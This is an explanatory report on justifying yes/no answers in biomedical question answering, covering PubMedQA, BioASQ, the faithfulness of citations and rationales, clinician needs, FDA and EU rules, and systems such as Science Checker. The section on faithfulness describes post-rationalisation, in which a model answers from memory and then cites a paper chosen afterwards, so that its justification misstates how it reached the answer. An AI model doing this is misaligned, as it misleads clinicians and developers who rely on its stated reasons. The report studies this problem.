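# Explainable biomedical question answering: justifying yes/no answers

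## Yes/no biomedical questions and the forms a justification can take

Biomedical question answering is a field of computer science that develops systems to answer ordinary-language questions about medicine or biology. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search engine for biomedical articles, instead returns a list of possibly relevant papers, which the reader must then study, filter and combine. Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues (2015), in *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*, gave that burden as a reason for starting BioASQ, a competition for systems that answer questions directly.

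A yes/no question is a question whose short answer is "yes" or "no", though some datasets also allow "maybe". The system usually receives the question with one or more research abstracts (the paragraph-long summaries that open scientific articles) and picks one of the permitted words, which is called the exact answer. In harder versions, it must find the abstracts itself. A doctor can do little with a bare "yes", so some systems also give a justification, which is anything a system presents to support its answer, such as a quoted sentence, a link to a study or a paragraph of explanation.

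Researchers in this area rely mostly on two datasets, PubMedQA and BioASQ.

### A question from PubMedQA

Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou (2011) use their research question as their title, *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm that often follows heart surgery, and coronary artery bypass grafting (CABG) is an operation that routes blood around narrowed heart arteries.

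The study reviewed data from 221 patients who had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. It excluded 14 patients who already had AF and 4 who had valve surgery at the same time, then compared the 77 who took statins beforehand with the 126 who did not. AF followed the operation in 16% of the statin group (about 12 patients) and 33% of the others (about 42 patients), a difference with p = 0.005. In a multivariate analysis, which takes several patient characteristics into account, the odds ratio for statin use was 0.327, meaning that the odds of AF were about a third as high with statins as without. The 95% confidence interval was 0.107 to 0.998, so its upper end was just below 1, the value for no difference. The study concluded that "preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG".

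Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) turned papers like this one into a test, *PubMedQA*. About 760,000 articles in PubMed had a question for a title, and about 120,000 of those had an abstract in labelled parts, typically ending in a conclusion that gave the authors' own answer to the question. Jin and colleagues removed the conclusion, kept it as the "long answer", and gave the system the rest of the abstract as "context". For the statin question, the system gets the 16% and the 33% but not the sentence with "seems to reduce" in it, and the correct exact answer is "yes".

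Jin and colleagues examined 200 of their labelled examples and found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities and 57.5% required comparing groups, as in the statin example. In 21%, the abstract gave numbers with no phrase like "significantly lower" to interpret them.

Two medical degree candidates labelled just 1,000 of the questions by hand. They first discarded about half the titles they looked at, because those could not be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". One annotator read the question, the context and the conclusion, while the other did not see the conclusion. When they disagreed, they discussed the question and dropped it if they still could not agree. The labels were 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". Half of the 1,000 questions form the test set.

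Another 61,200 questions have a long answer but no label. The remaining 211,300 are artificial. Jin and colleagues took papers whose titles are statements (for example, that certain electrocardiogram changes predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome) and turned each title into a question with a simple grammatical rule. They labeled the answer "no" if the title's verb was negated and "yes" otherwise. Few titles have a negated verb, so 92.8% of these answers are "yes", and a model trained on them could easily learn to default to "yes".

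A "yes" in PubMedQA also has a narrower meaning than a clinician might assume, because the annotators based it on the experiments in a single paper. For a question such as "Do patients benefit from drug X?", they answered "yes" if the treated and untreated groups differed significantly and "no" if they did not, so a small study that missed a real effect also counts as "no". They used "maybe" when a paper described conditions under which the statement holds and others under which it fails, or when a question covered several treatments and only some worked.

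The statin label is a "yes" about 203 patients at one hospital. Later evidence does not clearly support that answer. In *Perioperative Rosuvastatin in Cardiac Surgery*, Zheng, Jayaram and colleagues randomly assigned 1,922 heart-surgery patients to a statin or a placebo, and AF occurred in 21.1% of the statin group and 20.5% of the placebo group. *Preoperative statin therapy for adults undergoing cardiac surgery* (2024), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined eight trials with 5,592 participants. It reports a risk ratio for AF of 0.87, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.05, and concludes with low certainty that statins may make little or no difference. PubMedQA would still mark a "no" based on this later evidence as wrong.

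The human reference score for the dataset is 78.0% accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured it on the 500 test questions by comparing the answers of the annotator who could not see the conclusions with the final labels. The annotator who could see them scored 90.4%. Jin and colleagues regard both figures as lower bounds, since several annotators together usually do better than one. But each annotator also helped set the final labels, which tends to raise both scores. The 78.0% figure is therefore a useful but imprecise reference point for comparisons with machines. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of the 2026 models scores only 3.6 points higher, and the human figure is at the lower end of that model's interval (78.0 to 84.8).

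Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a system that always answers "yes" gets 55.2% on PubMedQA. Researchers therefore also report macro-F1. The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of the system's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" with equal weight, however rare the answer. The always-"yes" system scores zero on "no" and "maybe", so its macro-F1 is 23.7%. The two human annotators had a macro-F1 of 72.2% without the conclusions and 84.2% with them.

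### Questions that experts write for BioASQ

PubMedQA takes its questions from article titles, whereas biomedical experts write the questions for BioASQ, which has run every year since 2012, based on needs that arise in their own work. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. An expert from a European university, hospital or research institute writes a stand-alone question that asks for a yes or no, one named entity, a list, or a short summary. The expert then searches PubMed, selects enough articles to answer the question, and marks every relevant snippet in them (one or more whole consecutive sentences). If repeated searches don't turn up enough material, the expert discards the question. Since 2016, experts have used only the articles' abstracts.

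The expert then writes two answers based on the snippets, and explicitly not on personal experience. The exact answer is just "yes" or "no", and the ideal answer is a paragraph that gives the answer with supporting information for other experts in the same field. Krithara and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?" (CpG islands are stretches of DNA rich in a particular pair of bases, and transcription start sites are where a cell begins to copy a gene.) The exact answer is "yes". The ideal answer opens with "Yes" and explains, among other things, that the part of the gene copy next to the start site is much richer in CpG than the parts further along. *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 200 words for ideal answers written by systems in the competition.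 *BioASQ Synergy*, a paper on a sister task about developing topics such as COVID-19, describes the ideal answer as a "narrative justification of the exact answer", which is about as close as either dataset comes to asking for reasons explicitly. PubMedQA's long answer is a weaker justification. For the statin question, it restates the verdict in cautious words, and the figures that support the verdict are all in the context.

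The experts avoid controversial questions and questions with no clear answer in the literature. This keeps the reference answers clear, but it also leaves out questions that a surgeon might ask. The statin question, for example, would make a poor BioASQ question because a small hospital study and a large randomised trial support opposite answers.

The competition has three phases. In Phase A, a system receives only the questions and must find relevant documents and snippets. In Phase A+, it must also answer the questions using what it found. In Phase B, it answers from "gold" documents and snippets chosen by experts. If Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract were a gold document for the statin question, a Phase B system would receive it, while a Phase A+ system would first have to find it among tens of millions of records. In *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026)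 count 5,729 training questions, 1,541 of them yes/no, and 280 new test questions, 65 of them yes/no. The test questions come in four batches, and the best systems now answer every yes/no question in a Phase B batch correctly.

For several years the organisers gave some questions to a second expert and compared the two experts' work. The experts often chose different documents and snippets, with an average overlap (F1) below 50%, but their ideal answers agreed closely. Two good justifications for the same "yes" can therefore have few passages in common, and a system that quotes passages outside the gold snippets may still have quoted suitable evidence.

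### Four ways to back a "yes"

If a system has read Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract and answered "yes", the simplest justification it can show is an extract, a passage copied word for word from a source document. The natural choice is the results sentence that begins "Postoperative AF was significantly lower in the Statin group" and gives the two percentages. Because the wording is copied, the risk is in choosing which sentences to show. The next sentence of the abstract gives the confidence interval, whose upper limit is 0.998, and an extract that leaves it out makes the finding look firmer than it is.

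A citation links a statement in the answer to the study said to support it. Here the system might output "Patients who took statins before bypass surgery had less atrial fibrillation afterwards", followed by a link to the paper's PubMed record. The reader has to open the record to find out that the study was retrospective.

A rationale is an explanation of the answer that the model writes in its own words. For instance:

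> Yes. In one hospital's data, 16% of patients who took statins before bypass surgery developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 33% of those who did not. Statin use was still linked to lower odds after adjustment for other factors.

The last form is the reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. It tends to be longer and less polished:

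> The question is whether taking statins before surgery lowers the rate of atrial fibrillation (AF). AF occurred in 16% of the 77 patients who took statins and 33% of the 126 who did not, a difference that is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.005). The odds ratio is below 1, though its confidence interval nearly reaches 1. The study is retrospective, but the direction of the effect is consistent, so the answer is yes.

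A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what precedes it. A trace can therefore affect a "yes" that comes after it, but a rationale written after the "yes" cannot.

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) use a slightly different classification. In *Teach Me to Explain*, they reviewed 65 datasets of explanations in language processing and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Extracts are a kind of highlight, and rationales and traces are free text. Citations have no obvious place in this scheme, because a citation explains nothing until the reader looks up the source.

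### Support, plausibility and faithfulness

A justification can succeed in one respect and fail in another, and three respects matter most here.

Support is whether the cited or quoted evidence backs the answer. Computers can estimate it through textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract supports the statement "statins before bypass surgery reduce AF", Zheng and colleagues' abstract contradicts it, and an abstract about statins and kidney stones would leave it open.

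A justification is plausible if it convinces a human reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that a justification can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

A justification is faithful if it reflects what made the model give its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing a justification is to people, and that this confusion is dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program made the prediction.

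The statin question shows how the three can differ. A system might answer "yes" and cite Zheng and colleagues, explaining that statins reduce AF because they dampen inflammation, which helps to trigger AF after surgery. The explanation is plausible, and the trial supports part of it, because patients on the statin did have lower levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. But their rate of AF was no lower than with placebo. The citation therefore does not support the answer, and a reader who knows some cardiology but is short of time could easily miss this.

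If a model answered "yes" only because it had learned in training that most questions phrased like this one have that answer, the trace "questions of this form usually have the answer yes" would be faithful. But it would persuade nobody and provide no evidence about statins.

A justification can have support and plausibility but lack faithfulness. Suppose the claim about statins and AF appeared in the model's training text, and the model would have answered "yes" without an abstract. It then searches for a passage that agrees, finds Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract, and cites it. The citation is accurate and will satisfy a careful reader who follows it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for documents first and then having a language model answer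 from them). Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that it affects roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

Even when the cited paper supports the answer, a doctor should care whether the model used it to reach that answer, mostly because of the next question. A model that bases its answer on the retrieved abstracts will change that answer when the evidence changes. One that answers from memory and adds a citation afterwards will still answer "yes" when the search retrieves Zheng and colleagues' trial, and will look for another paper to cite.

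Researchers use "faithfulness" in different ways. Many use it for what this report calls support, as Wallat and colleagues complain, and another 2026 BioASQ task, on summaries of clinical cases, uses it for a score of factual consistency. Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement, so support is a precondition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require support. Theirs seems more useful for medical systems, since a developer needs a faithful account of a wrong answer to find the fault. If the model answered "yes" because it misread Zheng and colleagues' abstract, a citation to that abstract is faithful by this definition even though the abstract does not support the answer, and the citation leads the developer to the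 mistake.

Readers with time and access to the paper can judge support, and their reactions measure plausibility, but they cannot judge faithfulness by reading. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation that makes its users more accurate is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is even harder to judge with citations, because the faithful and the post-rationalised version can be the same sentence with the same link. Wallat and colleagues suspect that telling them apart takes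 evidence about the process that produced them.

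## Why clinicians and researchers need reasons, and how few systems gave them

A doctor who gets a "yes" from a machine has to decide whether to act on it, often with the patient still in the room. *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?* (Kell, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) gathers earlier findings on how clinicians deal with their questions. In primary care, clinicians have at least one question for every two patients. They look for answers to only about half of these, because they lack time or believe that no answer exists. They usually spend less than three minutes on each search. At those rates, a doctor who sees 30 patients in a day has about 15 questions, looks for answers to seven or eight, and spends less than 25 minutes searching in total.

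Many clinicians search with Google, which does not rank pages by the rigour of the research behind them. Others ask a colleague, whose memory may be incomplete or out of date. A system that answered from the current literature could improve on both, yet clinics rarely used one. Kell and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not trust the answers, partly because the systems don't show where the answers come from.

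Researchers usually have more time than clinicians, but a biologist still can't plan an experiment around a "yes" without knowing which species, dose or cell type it applies to.

### What a correct answer leaves out

Kell and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks, "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" A system might reasonably reply "trimethoprim 200mg", but the doctor can't tell whether that came from a national guideline or from one expert's opinion in a journal. The right dose may differ for a child or someone with impaired kidneys. Bacterial resistance varies by region and over time, and some patients may not need an antibiotic at all.

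Short answers can leave out details that doctors need. For urinary infections, Kell and colleagues report that NICE, the body that writes national health guidance in the UK, recommends 100 mg of slow-release nitrofurantoin twice a day for three days, or 50 mg four times a day if the slow-release form is unavailable. The recommendation applies only if the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is at least 45 ml per minute. A yes/no answer leaves out even more. The correct answer to "Is trimethoprim a treatment for urinary infections?" is "yes", but that doesn't help a doctor whose patient has a resistant infection.

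From examples like this, Kell and colleagues derived six criteria for a system that clinicians could trust:

1. Its answers come from reliable sources. Clinical guidelines and systematic reviews (studies that collect and assess all the research on a question) should count for more than case reports.
2. It gives guidance. "This review suggests the following" invites a doctor to think about how the advice applies, and a bare fact sounds final.
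3. Its answers suit the place where the clinician works. A hospital guideline from one English region may recommend regular bone scans for men on long-term hormone treatment for prostate cancer, but a doctor in another region may not have the scanners.
4. It gives a sufficient rationale. Kell and colleagues cite a finding that users prefer a paragraph to a short phrase, and they favour text copied from the source over a paraphrase.
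5. It deals properly with conflicting evidence. On spinal manipulation for headaches, one publication favours the treatment and two find the evidence inconclusive, and the doctor should hear about all three.
6. It communicates uncertainty, and gives no recommendation when the evidence is missing or poor.

Kell and colleagues use "rationale" broadly, to cover extracts as well as explanations in a model's own words. Only one of the six criteria mentions rationales, but the others also call for more than a one-word answer. If a system drew on excellent guidelines but answered only "yes", the clinician would have no way of knowing it had used them. Kell and colleagues support the criteria with argument and say that researchers still need to test them with users.

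They then rated nine datasets and systems. For each dataset, they mocked up a web page that a system built on it might show. The PubMedQA mock-up shows the short answer to the statin question above the conclusion of Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract. It met the rationale criterion, because it quotes the conclusion word for word, but no others. The page doesn't name the paper, and since each PubMedQA question comes with a single abstract, a system can't learn from the dataset what to do when studies disagree. BioASQ also met only the rationale criterion. None of the nine handled conflicting evidence, communicated uncertainty or took account of the clinician's location.

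### Seventy-nine studies, two with rationales

Three years later, Kell, Roberts and colleagues applied the same six criteria in a systematic review, *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (2024). They searched four databases on 7 February 2023 and followed citations in both directions. They included peer-reviewed papers that described and evaluated a complete question answering system for health professionals, and excluded systems for patients and papers about single components. Two reviewers screened each of the 7,506 records, and 79 studies qualified.

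For each study, the reviewers judged how completely the system met each criterion. They also used a checklist adapted from one for medical prediction models to assess the risk of bias, here meaning the risk that a study's design did not match the problem it claimed to solve. They rated 85% of the systems as high risk, mainly because many of the questions were unrealistically simple, and most were hypothetical and did not come from health professionals. Only five studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations.

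Only eight studies completely met any criterion. The table compares the two assessments.

| Criterion | Kell and colleagues, 2021: met, of 9 datasets and systems | Kell and colleagues, 2024: completely met, of 79 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | 4 | 5 |
| Guidance | 5 | no count given (most met it at least partly) |
| Suits the clinician's setting | 0 | no count given ("very few") |
| Sufficient rationale | 8 | 2 |
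| Conflicting evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 1 |

Most of the drop from eight of nine to two of 79 in the rationale row probably comes from a change in the standard. In 2021, a passage copied from the source was enough. In 2024, the reviewers described rationales as "justifications and sources" and counted only systems that met the criterion completely. The PubMedQA mock-up, which gives a conclusion without naming the paper, would presumably fail the 2024 standard. The earlier count also covered what a system trained on a dataset could show, while the review covered what published systems did show. Many of those systems were competition entries, built to score well on exact answers.

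The earlier figure is slightly uncertain because the paper's table and text are inconsistent about MEDIQA-AnS, a dataset of simplified answers for patients. It is the only item in the table not credited with a rationale, but according to the text, it has only a rationale.

One of the two credited systems, Science Checker, finds evidence sentences before it classifies the answer. The other, BioNumQA-BERT, encodes the numbers in an abstract separately from the words, and its developers found that this improved performance over using text alone. The review gives the statin question as an example of the kind BioNumQA-BERT answers.

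The review is inconsistent about whether any system communicated uncertainty. Kell and colleagues write in the abstract that no system communicated how confident it was in its answers or sources. In the results they credit one, Science Checker, with communicating uncertainties, but later write that none of the systems presented any information about certainty. They may have been counting two different things, such as a numerical confidence level in one place and an "unclear" verdict in the other, but they don't explain this. Either way, at most one system communicated uncertainty. Nearly all the systems computed a score for each candidate answer to choose between them, so developers could have shown users some indication of confidence, though a raw score is not necessarily a reliable one.

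Only seven studies had users assess a system's design, its usability or the relevance of its answers. Studies usually measured accuracy on a benchmark, and the reviewers advise practitioners to be cautious about any system advertised on accuracy alone.

The count of two rationales comes from an older generation of technology. Nine of the 79 studies used pretrained language models, for tasks such as extracting a span of text or reordering sentences. The review also covers only published work, so it would have missed any commercial product that no one had written up. It shows how little attention researchers paid to justification up to early 2023, not how often today's chat systems justify their answers.

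### What US law asks software to show

Developers in the United States have a legal incentive to show the evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software for health professionals from that category if it meets four conditions. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026.

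The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, including patient records, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, so the same tool offered to patients is a device. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient. A system that answers questions from research abstracts easily meets the first two conditions. Whether it is regulated depends largely on how it presents its reasons.

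The FDA's recommendations on this point are not binding, and developers may find another way to meet the condition. The software or its labelling should give:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs as input;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies;
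- the relevant facts about the patient, with a warning if something is missing or unexpected.

The FDA also wants the sources identified, with a date or version for guidelines, and the quality of the studies described. The information that matters most for the decision should come first, with more detail available, because a professional can't review large amounts of text.

Two examples in the guidance come close to question answering. In both, software ranks drugs for a patient by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The cancer drug software is not a device. It describes how the developers selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study (such as the number of patients and whether it was randomised) and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression treatment software is a device because the professional can't get the full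 reports or see which studies match the patient.

By that standard, a link to Sakamoto and colleagues' paper alone would be a weak justification for answering "yes" to the statin question. Following the cancer example, a better answer would add that the study covered 203 patients at one hospital and was not randomised. A surgeon who read that would have good reason to look for a larger trial.

The wording of the question also matters. Reference information about a condition and lists of treatment options qualify for the exemption, but specific treatment directives do not. However, the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules for a directive if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A developer is therefore safer answering "Do statins before heart surgery reduce atrial fibrillation?" than "Should this patient have a statin?"

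The exemption also depends on the professional having time. The FDA does not extend it to software for urgent decisions, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which grows under time pressure. In the cancer example, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. That is hard to reconcile with searches of under three minutes, in which a doctor could read one abstract but hardly the full reports behind a ranked list. The legal test, though, concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a tool can pass even if few users open a report.

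The guidance also does not clearly separate support from faithfulness. The FDA wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it faults a mammogram tool for not disclosing the key variables that influenced its recommendations. But a system that chose its citations after reaching its answer, to justify it, could still display everything in the cancer example.

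### What the EU AI Act requires

European law has no comparable exemption for software that shows its evidence. The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk. It applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, including providers outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The duties that already apply to these systems are light. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text as artificial in a machine-readable form. It does not require a question answering system to give a reason for its "yes". The transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary of the changes made in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on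 the timetable, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the marking duty for certain systems that were on the market before August.

Article 13 comes closer. It requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for a hospital or practice to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits. A question answering system would normally count as high-risk by being a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which EU device law requires for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A tool that answers general questions about the literature, rather than about a particular patient, is probably not a medical device, so only the lighter duties would apply.

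The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing products. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

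Medical devices may be outside these rules by 2028. The European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law in December 2025, and a committee of the European Parliament has largely kept the proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The July amendments also let the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

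Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation, but only to people affected by decisions that rely on certain listed systems. The list includes systems for emergency triage and for determining eligibility for public health services, but not systems that answer medical questions from the literature.

### Whether tested accuracy would be enough

Asking doctors to review the basis of every answer gives them more work, and health care providers have begun to object to a similar burden. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. The paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports this approach. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative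 AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups instead want the makers to be accountable for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. On that view, thorough testing before sale might help doctors more than reasons given with each answer.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that regulators should ask for good evidence that a system is accurate at a defined task, and should not insist that people can understand its workings. He points out that doctors often establish that a treatment works long before they can explain why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without fully knowing why it helps. Plausible explanations have also often been wrong. For example, Zheng and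 colleagues' trial did not support the inflammation explanation for statins.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Their targets include heat maps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced a model. The coloured area usually contains both relevant and irrelevant detail, and the map doesn't show which the model used. Doctors tend to assume it was the detail they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers find faults, but can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. They recommend careful validation instead, including on data from other hospitals.

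Both arguments are strong against explanations of a model's inner workings but much weaker against showing the evidence for an answer. The doctor who prescribes aspirin without knowing the mechanism can still read the trials, and London wants doctors to rely on that kind of evidence. A cited randomised trial reports an outcome in patients, which the reader can check without knowing anything about the model. The arguments apply more to reasoning traces than to citations, since a reader may take a trace for a record of how the model reached its answer.

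Relying on accuracy also requires accuracy figures that carry over to practice, and these are scarce for question answering. Kell and colleagues' review found that most systems had been tested on questions unlike those clinicians ask. Faults in the answer key, such as PubMedQA's "yes" to the statin question, also make high scores less reliable.

Even a sound accuracy figure is an average, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a system is right on 95% of a doctor's real questions, a doctor who asks seven or eight a day will get a wrong answer about every three days. An extract or a citation at least gives the doctor a chance to notice that a study was in children, or had only 40 patients. Experiments on readers have examined whether doctors do notice such details or simply trust an answer more because it has a reference.

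Question answering also differs from the diagnostic tasks for which the accuracy argument works best. When an algorithm classifies a mammogram, a biopsy can later show whether it was right, so developers can count its errors without examining its reasoning. No such test exists for whether statins prevent atrial fibrillation after surgery. The reference answer is someone's interpretation of the studies, and anyone who doubts it has to check those studies.

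## Extracting the evidence first and classifying it

Developers can ensure that the passages a system shows are the ones it used by splitting the work between two models. An extractor picks passages from the abstract. A classifier then receives only the question and those passages and outputs "yes" or "no". The reader sees the same passages. For the statin question, the extractor might pick the sentence with the 16% and the 33%, and the classifier would have to output "yes" with only that sentence as evidence.

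The system picks its passages before it answers, which rules out post-rationalisation. However, the classifier can still rely on patterns it learned in training, for instance that most questions of a certain kind have the answer "yes".

### From word counts to textual entailment

Early systems for BioASQ's yes/no questions used cruder methods. One looked up every word of the relevant passages in a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative, added up the ratings, and answered "yes" if the total was positive. These ratings have little to do with the question. For example, "Postoperative AF was significantly lower in the Statin group" describes a benefit to patients and supports a "yes", but a dictionary could easily rate "lower" as negative. *BioAMA* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) lists an accuracy of 46.1% for a 2017 system of this type.

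Sharma and colleagues treated the problem as textual entailment instead. Their system first turns the question into a statement. For example, if the question is whether the cancer drug trastuzumab is of potential use in prostate cancer, the system swaps the opening "is" with the noun phrase that follows it to state that trastuzumab is of potential use. A classifier then labels each sentence of the snippets as entailing the statement, contradicting it or doing neither. The system answers "yes" if at least as many sentences entail the statement as contradict it, so it also answers "yes" when every sentence is labelled "neither".

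BioASQ had too few questions to train such a classifier, so Sharma and colleagues started with one trained on a large set of general English sentence pairs. It represented each word as a vector (a list of numbers) learned from general text, which covers biomedical vocabulary poorly. They also had vectors learned from biomedical articles and Wikipedia, but these were not compatible with the general ones. To align the two sets, they used the words found in both to compute the orthogonal matrix *W* (in effect, a rotation) that brings the biomedical vectors as close as possible to the general ones. Applying *W* to the remaining biomedical words gave the classifier usable vectors for terms absent from its training data.

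The results were poor. On 500 BioASQ training questions, the system correctly answered 252 of the 444 "yes" questions and 33 of the 56 "no" questions, or 57.0% overall. Always answering "yes" would have scored 88.8%, but would have got every "no" question wrong. On the competition's test questions, the system's accuracy was about 65%, the second best result.

Sharma and colleagues also produced the justification, the ideal answer, separately from the verdict. A different component ranked the snippet sentences by relevance and joined ten of them. It did not use the sentence labels behind the "yes", so a reader could not tell from the ideal answer which sentences had counted for or against.

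### How Science Checker reaches a verdict

Science Checker, from the Paris company Opscidia, does connect the two. It is one of the two systems that Kell and colleagues credited with rationales in their 2024 review. Rakotoson, Massip and colleagues (2022), in *Science Checker*, designed it to help people without specialist training find out what the literature supports. It takes questions of a fixed form (whether agent X prevents, cures, causes or increases disease Y) and draws on about 3 million open-access health articles from Europe PMC, a public archive of biomedical papers. It works as follows:

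1. The system searches for abstracts about the agent and the disease. The verb plays no part in the search.
2. It cuts each abstract into overlapping windows of a few sentences, with at most 350 tokens (words or parts of words) in each. If the windows are three sentences long and overlap by one, the first holds sentences 1 to 3, the next holds sentences 3 to 5, and so on.
3. For every token in a window, the extractor estimates how likely it is that a relevant passage starts there and how likely it is that one ends there. The text between the best start and the best end becomes the extract. A window with nothing relevant gives no extract.
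4. The system joins the extracts from one abstract and drops any repetition.
5. The classifier reads the question and the joined extracts and outputs "yes", "no" or "neutral". "Neutral" means that the extracts do not allow an answer.
6. The abstracts vote. The verdict is "affirmative" if "yes" dominates, "negative" if "no" does, "balanced" if the papers are divided, and "neutral" if they do not allow an answer.

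The user gets the verdict with each paper's extracts and label, and can trace every vote to its source. Each abstract gets one vote, however small or weak the study, so the overall vote is a poor guide when studies disagree.

Rakotoson and colleagues illustrate the task with the question "Does Hydroxychloroquine cure COVID-19?" Hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and rheumatic diseases, attracted great interest early in the pandemic. The example has two abstracts, both with the answer "no", so the verdict would be "negative".

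The first abstract, however, is about who catches the virus. Among 14,520 people tested, 0.23% of those who tested positive had been taking the drug, compared with 0.25% of those who tested negative. The abstract concludes that the findings raise doubts about the drug's "protective role". They cannot show whether the drug helps people who are already infected, so "neutral" would have been a better label. The search ignores the verb, which is probably why it returned this paper.

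A reader could not know this from "negative" alone, but can spot the word "protective" in the extract and discount that vote. The reader can also work out from the percentages that only about 35 of the 14,520 people were taking the drug, very few to base any conclusion on. The second abstract does concern treatment, but only of hospital patients who needed oxygen.

### What the 95.6% measured

Rakotoson and colleagues trained the extractor on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then on BioASQ and PubMedQA questions whose answers appear word for word in the text. They trained the classifier on PubMedQA's "yes", "no" and "maybe" labels and BioASQ's yes/no questions. Because "yes" is so common in both, they added synthetic examples, up to 30% of each class. They made some by machine-translating a text into another language and back, and created extra "neutral" examples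 by mixing up texts.

The paper's abstract gives an F1 score of 95.6%. That figure belongs to the classifier reading the text without any extraction. The results for the same type of classifier differ a good deal depending on its input:

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The text, with no extraction | 96.55% | 95.60% |
| Extracts, as in Science Checker | 95.07% | 86.15% |
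| Summaries written by another model | 98.79% | 97.11% |

Reading only the extracts lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points but macro-F1 by more than 9, so the additional errors probably fell mostly on the rarer answers. Summaries gave the best scores, but Rakotoson and colleagues chose extracts because a reader can trace an extract to its source, while a summary might add information that the source does not contain.

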